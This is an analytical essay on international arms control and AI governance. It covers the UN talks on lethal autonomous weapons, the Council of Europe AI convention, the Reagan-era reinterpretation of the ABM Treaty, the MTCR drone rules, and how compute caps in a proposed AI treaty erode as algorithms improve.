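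The other word was "identify", which some delegations took to mean recognising an object that matches a given profile and others took to mean creating the profile. Under the second reading, the rules would not cover a drone that searches for tanks using a pattern loaded by its crew, because the crew had created the pattern. The December text restored "identify" but stated that the rules still cover a weapon even if a human sets the parameters of its targets.

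In September some delegations tried to define the weapons by their design purpose or main function, which could have let a manufacturer avoid the rules by describing a weapon as something else. The group did not adopt these proposals, but it added a sentence about a "specific group of targets". The chair explained on the last day that this meant a group that personnel had picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. The definition would apparently cover a drone sent to find any tank in a valley, but not a missile fired at a column that an officer has identified. Many real missions lie between these cases, and future negotiators would have to decide how much the officer must know about the column.

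Israel's delegate similarly argued that once personnel have chosen a specific target, a human has already made the critical judgement, according to the United Nations transcript. He asked the group to delete a reference to the "moment of engagement". The chair had raised the same issue in 2025, asking whether people could exercise their judgement before the system selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If they can, an army may comply by approving a mission hours before the weapon finds anything to attack; otherwise, it needs someone watching, or at least reachable, when the weapon is about to fire.

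At the March session, the United States refused the central term, "human control", and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, as Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. An outsider can partly test control, for instance by asking whether an operator could have stopped the weapon, whereas good faith depends on what the operator believed. Many delegations rejected the American phrase, and the final report kept both control and judgement. But if the chair and Türkiye repeated the report's wording accurately, it now reads "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer clearly describes the control. American consent may have depended on this change, though nobody involved has said so publicly.

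Small changes to verbs can matter as much. The December text recommended that states ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limits and expected effects "are understood". In September the chair changed this to ensuring that they can be understood, because he thought actual understanding was difficult to ensure. An army could meet the new wording by providing a good manual, even if its operators never read it.

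### Statements of understanding

A delegation that has run out of time to change a text can still put its own reading on record. Türkiye did so on the last day, before the report was complete. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate offered to join the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new legal obligations. Türkiye took "must", wherever it appeared in the text, to restate duties only to the extent that each state already had them. Türkiye has not joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal reviews of new weapons, so on this reading the "must" in the paragraph on reviews created no new duty for Türkiye.

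The statement also said that references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing international humanitarian law and did not require constant direct control. It said that a rule about changes to a weapon's mission did not prevent the weapon from acting autonomously within limits that a person had approved earlier. Türkiye added that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. It asked for all this to appear in the record and on the convention's website, and the chair agreed.

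Türkiye's statement does not change what the other 127 states accepted. The report has no legal force, so for now the statement's effect is political. If the report later becomes the basis of a treaty, lawyers may consult the negotiating history where the treaty's wording is unclear, and that history will include Türkiye's reading. Türkiye could also cite its statement to show that it never accepted the stricter meaning.

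The chair used the same method to protect the text. Before the final round, he read out the understanding that "is capable of" applied to the whole definition and that a system's purpose was irrelevant. He also recorded that the group had considered but not adopted the narrower proposals, which would make it harder for a government to revive them later as an interpretation of the text.

### The dispute over precision and predictability

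The argument about wording stems from a disagreement about what the weapons can do. Russia, the United States and others hold that existing law is sufficient, according to ThePrint. IHL already prohibits indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and states on both sides of the debate accept that it applies to autonomous weapons. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions. He also said, without offering figures, that the weapons had big advantages that could reduce the harm done in war.

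The United States made the case for precision in more detail in a 2018 working paper for the group, which gave examples of automation that had already reduced risks to civilians or could do so. They included munitions that disarm themselves, software that estimates civilian harm before a strike, and guidance that keeps a weapon on its target. These benefits are real, but in most of the examples a person still chooses what to attack, so the examples are weaker evidence about systems that choose targets themselves.

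The ICRC objects more to how autonomous weapons select targets than to how accurately they hit them. A user who sends one out may not know what it will strike, or when. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army has used to carry soldiers. The bus may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon reaches it, and even an accurate weapon would then hit the wrong target. For attacks on people, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing, because they would have to recognise someone who is wounded or trying to surrender. It also notes that armed groups have acquired and misused other weapons.

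This evidence comes from legal analysis and comparable weapons, and includes no measured error rates. Battlefield data are scarce. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have been used in some conflicts, but not widely. The US military also reportedly used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran. That case shows how fast AI can generate targets, but not how well a weapon would perform without a person between target identification and the strike.

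Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees with the sceptics about reliability. Varella quotes him as saying that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Anthropic knows its own models well, but Amodei said this during a contract dispute with the Pentagon. His claim also covers only frontier systems like Anthropic's, and a simple weapon that homes in on radar signals may be much more predictable.

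Both sides can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a drone's software classifies 99 percent of vehicles correctly and attacks everything it classifies as a tank. In an area with 10 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, about 1 percent of its strikes hit civilians. In an area with 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it attacks about 10 of each, so half of its strikes hit civilians. A human crew that is right 95 percent of the time would attack about 50 civilian vehicles in the second area. The software is more accurate than the crew, as the American argument suggests, but its results depend so heavily on how many civilian vehicles are nearby that a commander could badly misjudge them. Drones running the same software would also all make the same mistakes.

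The July draft would have made it easier to check claims that the weapons are precise. It required states to test the weapons in realistic and varied conditions and to ensure that their targeting functions were adequately predictable and reliable. Critics objected that these terms have no agreed meaning in IHL, and the chair acknowledged this on 3 September. He tried to explain the terms in the text, but delegates removed them in closed negotiations. Pakistan had answered the objection in March, arguing that delegates should ask whether a safeguard deals with the new problem, not whether its words already appear in IHL. The states that claim the weapons are precise had good reason to want an agreed measure of precision, so their resistance to these terms weakens their case somewhat. However, a state may also fear that rivals would ignore the measure or use it to demand secret test data.

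### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations grew while the text was shrinking. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

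A single objection could block agreement in Geneva. Before the conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch negotiations on rules for the weapons. They wanted a treaty within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which summarised reporting by The Guardian.

Russia began with a procedural objection to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, which prevented the conference from adopting an agenda. Formal work stopped before noon on the first day. Six hours later the conference's president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, was still trying to resolve the dispute, and he continued closed consultations the next day. Russia's delegate promised his country's "full, positive and constructive support", but campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism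 of its own alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine.

Procedural delay works because a conference has a closing date. Every day spent on the agenda leaves less time for the substance, and tired delegates who fear going home with nothing become more willing to accept a weak text. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had stalled deliberately and had not acted in good faith, while the American delegation had looked for a statement that everyone could accept. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing the same source, reported that the talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. On the final day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president over the exclusion of several states that are not parties to the convention.

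The United States was more cooperative in manner, but it did not want a binding treaty either. It told delegates that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week. It also proposed a five-year timetable, which Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected, saying that states can conclude a whole treaty in 15 months. According to The Guardian, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany had both joined the 42-state statement in 2025, so states that are ready to negotiate are not always ready to accept new law, and campaigners' counts may overstate support for a binding treaty.

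The conference gave states until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Thoni told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak, which relied on the French-language Swiss broadcaster RTS, gives the replacement as "develop", probably a translation of the French "élaborer". A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a binding treaty, as it did for the committee that the General Assembly set up in 2019 to draft a convention on cybercrime. But that committee's mandate named a convention as the goal, while the CCW mandate leaves the legal force of the result open. This omission matters more than the choice of verb. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

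Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she accepted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Thoni said that the next two years would clarify which weapons states could prohibit under IHL and which they could regulate. In den Bosch had described the September report as a "monumental result". There is a fair argument for this view, because the United States, Russia, China and Israel develop or possess the most advanced military AI, and a stricter text without them would lose the value of their consent to a common definition and some form of control. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the September text a first step towards talks on a treaty.

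The argument for delay is weaker because the weapons are still developing. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer. An army that builds its tactics, factories and training around autonomous drones by 2028 will have more to lose from a limit than it has today. Delay therefore makes states more likely to refuse a limit later, even if every delegation works in good faith for the two years.

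The majority can start negotiations despite the veto. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, points to Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties have a negotiating conference convened. Sixty-five would be enough, and 70 had endorsed negotiations by September. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt protocols in the same way as states adopted the convention itself, which was by consensus, so the veto might return at the end. States could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did before concluding their treaty in 2008. The CCW's parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, but they have added no protocol since 2003.

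A treaty made elsewhere would probably not bind Russia or the United States. Supporters must therefore choose between a weak agreement that includes the leading military powers and a stronger one that those powers can ignore. As long as supporters prefer the weak agreement, each of those powers can demand further concessions by withholding its consent, without threatening to leave.

### The Council of Europe convention

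The Council of Europe's AI convention shows how states can weaken a treaty and still make it legally binding. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union. Its members negotiated the text with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, and adopted it in May 2024.

The hardest dispute concerned private companies. The EU wanted the convention to cover them in the same way as public bodies, while the United States, with support from several other countries, wanted to let each government decide. The final text of Article 3 applies the convention in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must address the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose, but it may either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures".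 It must declare its choice and can change it later. A government could comply through voluntary industry standards if it could argue that they were appropriate.

The same article exempts activities that protect national security interests, on the understanding that they respect international law and democratic institutions. Research and development is also mostly exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Bargaining had less to do with the exclusion of national defence, because the Council's 1949 founding statute already places defence outside its work.

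Negotiators at the Council of Europe kept the provisions and let each state decide how far to apply some of them, whereas opponents in the CCW talks removed provisions for everyone. Non-member states had no vote on the final adoption, so their influence came from how much others wanted them to sign. The United States signed in September 2024, along with the EU, Britain and others. New technology seems to have mattered less here than in the CCW talks. Negotiations started before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the dispute over companies was mainly about how far an international treaty should reach into domestic regulation.

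The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. No signatory ratified it in the first year after it opened for signature.

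## Reinterpreting a treaty so that new technology is allowed

A government that doesn't want to leave a treaty can announce that the limit it accepted never covered its new technology. It needs a legal argument for this, which lawyers will judge by rules that bind all states.

Articles 31 and 32 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) set out the rules for interpreting treaties. An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter must also consider any later agreement between the parties about the meaning, and any later practice that shows such agreement. The interpreter can then use the negotiating record to confirm the result, or to settle the meaning if the earlier steps leave it ambiguous or produce an absurd result.

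States have some freedom to reinterpret a treaty through the way they later apply it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that old treaties against "poison or poisonous weapons" do not cover nuclear weapons, because states had always applied the phrase to weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate. Nuclear weapons fell outside it even though radiation poisons people. Old terms can also come to cover new things. In 2009 the same court held that the word "comercio" in an 1858 river treaty covers tourism, because parties that use a general term in a treaty with no end date must expect its meaning to develop.

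One party cannot reinterpret a treaty alone. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) treat a single party's practice as only a supplementary aid to interpretation. They also note that states have not generally accepted that practice can amend a treaty. A government that needs an exception can ask for one openly. In 1877, during a war with Russia, the Ottoman Empire announced that its ambulances would carry a red crescent, although the Geneva Convention of 1864 prescribed a red cross. The other parties accepted this for the duration of the war without changing the general rule.

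One government's reinterpretation of a treaty has legal force only if it was already correct or the other parties come to accept it. But rivals rarely take arms control disputes to court, so a government may be able to act on a wrong interpretation for years.

### The ABM Treaty and "other physical principles"

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. Each side gave up nationwide missile defences, which left the other able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The treaty let each country defend two areas, with up to 100 interceptors in each area (*Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, Federation of American Scientists). A 1974 protocol cut this to one area.

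Article II defines an ABM system as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory". It then describes such a system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V bans developing, testing or deploying ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Article III bans deployment outside the permitted areas, while Article IV allows development and testing at agreed ranges.

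The negotiators also initialled a set of agreed statements, reproduced in FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). Statement D concerns ABM systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, that might be "created in the future". "Specific limitations" on these systems would be subject to discussion and agreement, to ensure that neither side deployed ABM systems except as Article III allowed.

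In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defence that included weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the ABM Treaty "approved and authorized" the testing and development of systems based on new physical concepts, and banned only their deployment. According to Bunn's *The ABM Treaty and National Security* (1990), which is highly critical of this "broad" reading, the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, had prepared the case for it in two and a half weeks. The administration consulted only one of the treaty's American negotiators, Paul Nitze, who was by then an adviser to Reagan.

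Sofaer argued that "currently consisting of" limits Article II to the components known in 1972. A laser is then not an ABM system, so Article V does not stop anyone from testing one in orbit. Statement D, he said, confirms this, since it would be unnecessary if Article II already covered future systems. The two readings differ on only part of what the treaty covers:

| System | Traditional reading | Broad reading |
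|---|---|---|
| Laser at a fixed site on a test range | Testing allowed | Testing allowed |
| Laser in orbit | Testing banned | Testing allowed |
| 1972-type interceptor in orbit | Testing banned | Testing banned |
| Laser deployed as a defence | Banned without further agreement | Banned without further agreement |

The traditional reading fits the text better. The word "currently" suggests that the component list describes 1972 technology, while the definition depends on what a system does. Statement D calls the future devices "ABM systems", which would be a strange name if the term covered only interceptors, launchers and radars. The treaty also has no end date, and a permanent ban that did not cover new inventions would soon lose its purpose.

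Statement D also serves a purpose under the traditional reading. Article III lets each side deploy interceptors, launchers and radars in its permitted area, and a ground-based laser is none of these. Statement D makes clear that neither side may add such a laser until both agree on its limits. The word "created" also fits the traditional reading, because Article IV lets a country develop and test a fixed laser at a test range.

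The last row of the table is the biggest problem for the broad reading. The ban on deployment in Article III and the ban on testing in Article V both apply to "ABM systems". If a laser can be tested in space because it is not an ABM system, then Article III doesn't ban its deployment either. The administration therefore had to find the deployment ban in Statement D, but that statement only refers back to the ban in Article III and promises talks.

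Abram Chayes, a former State Department legal adviser, and Antonia Chayes, a former under secretary of the Air Force, defended the treaty's traditional reading in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1986. They relied on the ordinary meaning of the text and the parties' conduct since 1972. Their article, on what they called the "Great Reinterpretation Caper", also appeared in the Congressional Record of 13 March 1987, according to govinfo, the US government's document service.

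Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation in 1972, responded to Sofaer's claims about the negotiating record. In his 1987 book *Policy versus the Law*, he recalled that the delegation had put "currently" into Article II so that the definition would cover later technology. Garthoff and seven other negotiators also described the list of components as "illustrative, not definitive" in a joint letter, which Bunn reprinted.

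The broad reading had some support in the negotiating record. The day after McFarlane's broadcast, Nitze wrote him a secret memorandum, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, which called the legal issue ambiguous. Nitze wrote that the Soviet negotiators had resisted strict controls on futuristic systems and had only reluctantly accepted the limit on deployment. But Bunn finds in the same record that the Soviet negotiators repeatedly accepted the American proposal to cover all technologies. Even if Nitze was right about the Soviet side, the negotiating record would matter only if the text and later practice left the question open.

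Nitze also worried that Sofaer's method would weaken the American case against a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the United States said violated the treaty. Moscow said the radar tracked objects in space, which Agreed Statement F permits without any stated qualification. The American charge depended on reading that statement in light of the whole treaty, whereas Sofaer's method meant reading single sentences in isolation. The Soviet Union admitted in 1989 that the radar was a violation.

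### The technical claims behind the pressure

Supporters of the new, broad reading said technology had made the question urgent. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which defended this reading, described some SDI experiments as so unexpectedly successful that the government had to establish exactly what the treaty allowed. According to the paper, the broad reading would make research faster and cheaper.

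The most dramatic claims concerned the X-ray laser, a project at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The design surrounded a nuclear bomb with thin metal rods. The explosion would turn the rods into hot gas, which would emit narrow beams of X-rays just before dispersing. If each rod pointed at a different missile, one bomb could destroy many missiles. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb and co-founder of the laboratory, promoted the idea to the government.

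In December 1983 Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that the X-ray laser was entering its engineering phase. A year later he wrote to Nitze and McFarlane that a device the size of an executive desk might be able to shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, thought both letters badly overstated the results. Underground tests had produced some evidence of an X-ray laser, but nobody had shown it could be bright enough for a weapon, and the desk-sized version existed only in theory. Woodruff drafted corrections, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, did not let him send them. Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985, the same month that McFarlane announced the broad reading.

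Physicists at Los Alamos, the rival weapons laboratory, also found that some of the light Livermore had recorded came from its own instruments, which glowed under the bomb's radiation and made the beam look brighter than it was. In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society concluded that nobody had yet proved that a militarily useful X-ray laser was possible. The programme ended in the early 1990s without producing a weapon.

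We don't know how far Teller's letters influenced the new reading of the treaty. Nitze's memorandum does not mention the X-ray laser. The laser's underground tests in Nevada were allowed without the broad reading, while a test in orbit would also have violated the 1963 treaty against nuclear explosions in space. But two of the officials who handled the reinterpretation had received an account of the technology that the head of the programme considered false, and had not received his correction.

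The administration also exaggerated Soviet progress, according to Bunn. After Reagan's 1983 speech, senior officials claimed that the Soviet Union spent far more than the United States on technologies such as laser weapons and led in many of them. The Defense Department itself estimated that matching the whole Soviet laser programme would cost roughly $1 billion a year. SDI alone spent over $700 million on lasers in 1990, all of it for missile defence, whereas much of the Soviet work had other purposes.

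American intelligence had worried most about a laser at the Sary Shagan test range in Kazakhstan, partly because of how much electricity the building used and the large mirror system that directed the beam. In July 1989 Soviet officials let American visitors inspect it. They found a 20-kilowatt laser, about a hundredth as powerful as the largest American weapon laser, and a second system, also far too weak to destroy missiles. The Soviet Union had stronger lasers elsewhere.

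The case that SDI needed the broad reading was also weak in 1985. Nitze wrote that the traditional reading was sufficient for the whole planned programme of $26 billion over five years. In a 1987 memorandum, *Broad Interpretation*, he refers to Delta 180, a successful interception in orbit that SDI had designed within the stricter rules. The test used two spacecraft that SDI had launched, rather than a missile and an interceptor. The Heritage Foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*, however, argues that the bans on mobile, maritime and space-based tests severely hampered SDI. Both accounts may be right, because engineers planned the tests to comply with the treaty and may have left out better ones.

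### How Congress blocked the broad reading

The Soviet Union called the new, broad reading "a deliberate deceit", and several American allies objected. Within days, Secretary of State George Shultz announced a compromise. The administration considered the broad reading "fully justified" but would continue to conduct SDI tests under the stricter one. Reagan had set out this decision in a directive of 11 October, which is listed in the State Department's *SDI and Strategic Modernization*.

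The Senate had its own reason to resist, since its approval of treaties would mean little if a president could later adopt an interpretation it had never been given. Sofaer first claimed that the 1972 ratification debate supported him. After senators found that he had omitted or misrepresented important statements, he withdrew the claim and blamed "young lawyers" on his staff. He then argued that a president could disregard many of the explanations given to the Senate.

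In 1987 Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, concluded that Sofaer's analyses were in "serious error" after examining the ratification debate, the parties' later practice and the negotiating record. Sofaer replied with a 300-page study. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, the study found that the treaty did not clearly prohibit the tests but that the Senate had been misled about its meaning before ratification. This was a damaging concession, because it meant that the Nixon administration had explained the treaty to the Senate differently from Sofaer.

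Nunn and Senator Carl Levin then proposed using Congress's control of the budget to bar SDI tests that went beyond the traditional reading. Congress passed a modified version in late 1987 and renewed it in later years. When the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988, it added a condition that presidents must interpret treaties according to the understanding the president and the Senate shared at ratification, unless Congress approves a change.

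The dispute also delayed talks on cutting nuclear missiles, because until September 1989 the Soviet Union refused to sign a strategic arms treaty without an agreement on the meaning of the ABM Treaty. Such an agreement would have been a lawful way to allow more testing, since the Vienna Convention recognises such later agreements between the parties. American officials considered one, and an internal State Department draft, *A Possible Approach to What Testing the ABM Treaty Permits*, described the question of acceptable terms as the most difficult space and defence issue within the government.

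President George H. W. Bush kept the broad reading as official policy. President Bill Clinton's administration returned to the traditional reading in July 1993. The broad reading had lasted nearly eight years, but first Shultz's compromise and then Congress had kept the United States from conducting any tests under it.

### The demarcation agreement and the exit of 2002

The treaty did contain a real ambiguity, though not the one Sofaer had used. Article VI forbids giving non-ABM missiles "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or testing them "in an ABM mode". In 1972 the American delegation said it would count tests against targets that flew like strategic missiles as tests in an ABM mode, but it did not specify a speed or range. By September 1987 FAS considered the broad reading meritless, but it also found that the treaty gave too little guidance on such terms and needed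 new definitions based on thresholds.

The ambiguity mattered more after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq fired short-range missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The United States wanted better defences against such missiles, but effective ones might also stop some strategic missiles. In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed a demarcation agreement. It allowed interceptors that flew at up to 3 kilometres per second, if they were tested only against targets that flew no faster than 5 kilometres per second and no farther than 3,500 kilometres. The same limits on targets applied to faster interceptors, but each country judged for itself whether these complied with the treaty. The agreement also banned space-based interceptors for defence against shorter-range missiles.

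The target's speed determines how much time the defence has. An intercontinental missile's warhead travels at about 7 kilometres per second. A defender who detects it 700 kilometres away has 100 seconds to hit it, compared with 140 seconds for a target travelling at the agreed speed limit.

American critics saw the 1997 agreement as a new restriction. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinton's ABM Treaty Muddle* had already argued that the treaty was never meant to limit defences against shorter-range missiles. Clinton told congressional leaders in January 1995 that he did not want to expand the treaty's limits. He never submitted the agreement to the Senate, and it did not enter into force, although Russia ratified it in 2000.

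The Reagan administration had read the treaty loosely so that it could test more, but George W. Bush's administration read it strictly, which strengthened its case for leaving. In October 2001 the Pentagon postponed missile defence tests that would have used a radar on Aegis warships, saying they might violate the treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) replied that the radar would only gather data and would not help track or intercept missiles. It added that the two countries had already agreed that the treaty allowed the tests needed for the Navy's planned defences against short- and medium-range missiles.

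In December 2001, Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states. Russia called the decision a mistake. The day after the treaty ended in June 2002, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force.

### Drones under rules written for missiles

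The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) shows how much easier it is to reinterpret a political commitment than a treaty. Seven industrial countries founded it in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and it now has 35 members. They follow common export guidelines, which they change only by consensus.

The strictest rules cover Category I, which includes complete rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. The founders regarded 500 kilograms as the approximate weight of a simple nuclear warhead and 300 kilometres as an important distance in a regional conflict. Members apply a "strong presumption" of denial to Category I exports. A system with the same range and a smaller payload usually falls into Category II, where governments decide on exports case by case.

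The rules covered drones from the start because a state could turn a large one into a cruise missile by replacing its equipment with a warhead. In 1987 most drones were targets for gunnery practice or carried cameras. By the 2010s, armies wanted large drones that could watch an area for hours, fire small missiles and return to base. The American MQ-9 Reaper can carry about 1,700 kilograms and fly well over 300 kilometres, so it belongs in Category I.

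The United States asked the other members to change the rules to treat slower drones more leniently. After more than two years of talks without consensus, the Trump administration acted unilaterally. In July 2020 it announced that it would treat Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II, which removed the presumption of denial. The written rules stayed the same. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review exports of large military drones much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, which the regime does not cover.

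Neither decision broke international law. The MTCR's guidelines are not legally binding and let each government decide on its own exports. The Vienna Convention does not apply, and no other party could claim a breach, whereas the Soviet Union could under the ABM Treaty.

There was a strong case that the old category no longer fitted drones like the Reaper. A Reaper is slow, easy to see on radar and expensive to lose, so it would be a poor way to deliver a nuclear weapon. A country that couldn't buy one might still be able to buy an F-16, which carries more and flies much faster. China, which is not a member, was also selling armed drones to countries that the United States had refused, so those countries often bought from China instead.

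However, speed is a poor way to distinguish drones from missiles. The German V-1 of 1944, an early cruise missile, flew at about 640 kilometres per hour and carried a warhead of about 850 kilograms. Russia has attacked Ukrainian cities with Iranian-designed drones that fly slower than 200 kilometres per hour. Their payloads are too small for Category I, but they show that a slow aircraft can serve as a missile. The 2020 policy kept the old rules for cruise missiles, so officials still have to judge what an aircraft is for. Another member could now choose a test that lets it sell its own product.

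### Words in AI texts that invite rereading

A government could reinterpret several common terms in AI texts to allow new technology. For example, "human control", a term delegates fought over in Geneva, does not specify how much attention a person must give each decision. Suppose one officer supervises a system that proposes 300 targets an hour and strikes each one unless the officer cancels, which leaves 12 seconds per target. A government could claim that the officer controls every strike because the officer can cancel it, even if nobody could assess targets that quickly.

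Any compute threshold depends on the term "training run", which has a weakness similar to Article II's list of components. Developers now also train models by having them attempt problems and learn from their own answers. Suppose a treaty sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer uses 6 × 10²³ on learning from text, 9 × 10²³ on generating practice answers and 10²³ on updating the model with those answers. The total of 1.6 × 10²⁴ exceeds the limit. But a government could argue that generating answers is ordinary use of a model, not training. Only 7 × 10²³ would then count, and the run would be legal.

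"Research" is probably the hardest term to define. The ABM Treaty did not restrict research, and its chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development began with field tests of a prototype, which the other side could observe from a distance. An AI model has no comparable stage, because the same files can serve as an experiment or a working tool. A government could let 5,000 employees of its weapons laboratories use a forbidden model and call the work research because it had not released the model to the public. Negotiators could make this harder by defining research by the computing power it uses and the number of people with access, since inspectors would have some chance of checking both.

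## Numerical limits that technology overtakes

Negotiators can avoid arguments over the meaning of words such as "research" by limiting something inspectors can count, such as tons of shipping or arithmetic operations. But these limits usually apply to the inputs to a weapon or an AI model, while the parties care about what it can do. The limits therefore constrain the parties less as engineers learn to get more capability from each ton or operation.

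The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 depends on numerical limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. Their draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs need no approval. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP covers post-training, the further training of a model that already exists. The draft needs this cap because developers have already published many models that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and nobody can withdraw them.

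The draft also lets people keep small groups of chips outside monitored facilities, up to the equivalent of 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not do much with 2025 methods.

### What a fixed cap is worth after three years

If algorithmic progress makes training compute g times as effective each year, a training run capped at 10²⁴ FLOP and carried out t years from now would match a run of 10²⁴ × gᵗ FLOP today. With g = 3, a capped run three years from now would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which the EU now presumes systemic risk. With g = 6, it would match one of 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

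To keep the limit where it started, the parties would have to divide the cap by the same factor. At g = 3, the cap would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP within three years.

| g | Value of a 10²⁴ run after three years | Cap needed to stand still | Time until 10²² FLOP does what 10²⁴ does today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
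| 6 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ | 2 years |

The last column shows when a developer could match today's largest legal model without seeking permission. Hidden clusters become more useful at the same rate. After three years at g = 3, the 16 chips that now need two years to train such a model would need only 27 days. To restore the original margin, the parties would have to cut the allowance from 16 chips to about 0.6 of a chip. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects compute limits to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip is ever enough to train a dangerous model.

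The draft does let its governing bodies change the thresholds, but they would have to lower them again and again just to stand still.

### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of g differ by more than a factor of ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment for governments, gives a range of 2 to 6. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about 3 to 4, one of them a guess by Amodei. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. The essay adds that this guess might be different on another day.

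Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show how sensitive these numbers are. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) to place 179 models on one scale of capability, C. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where F is the training compute in FLOP, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, and g = exp(Δb/k). The central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give a g of about 6.

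The value of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Using only Llama 2 gives a g of 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. A lower k means that less of the improvement comes from compute and more from better methods. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. More data could settle the matter, but few leading developers now disclose how much compute they use.

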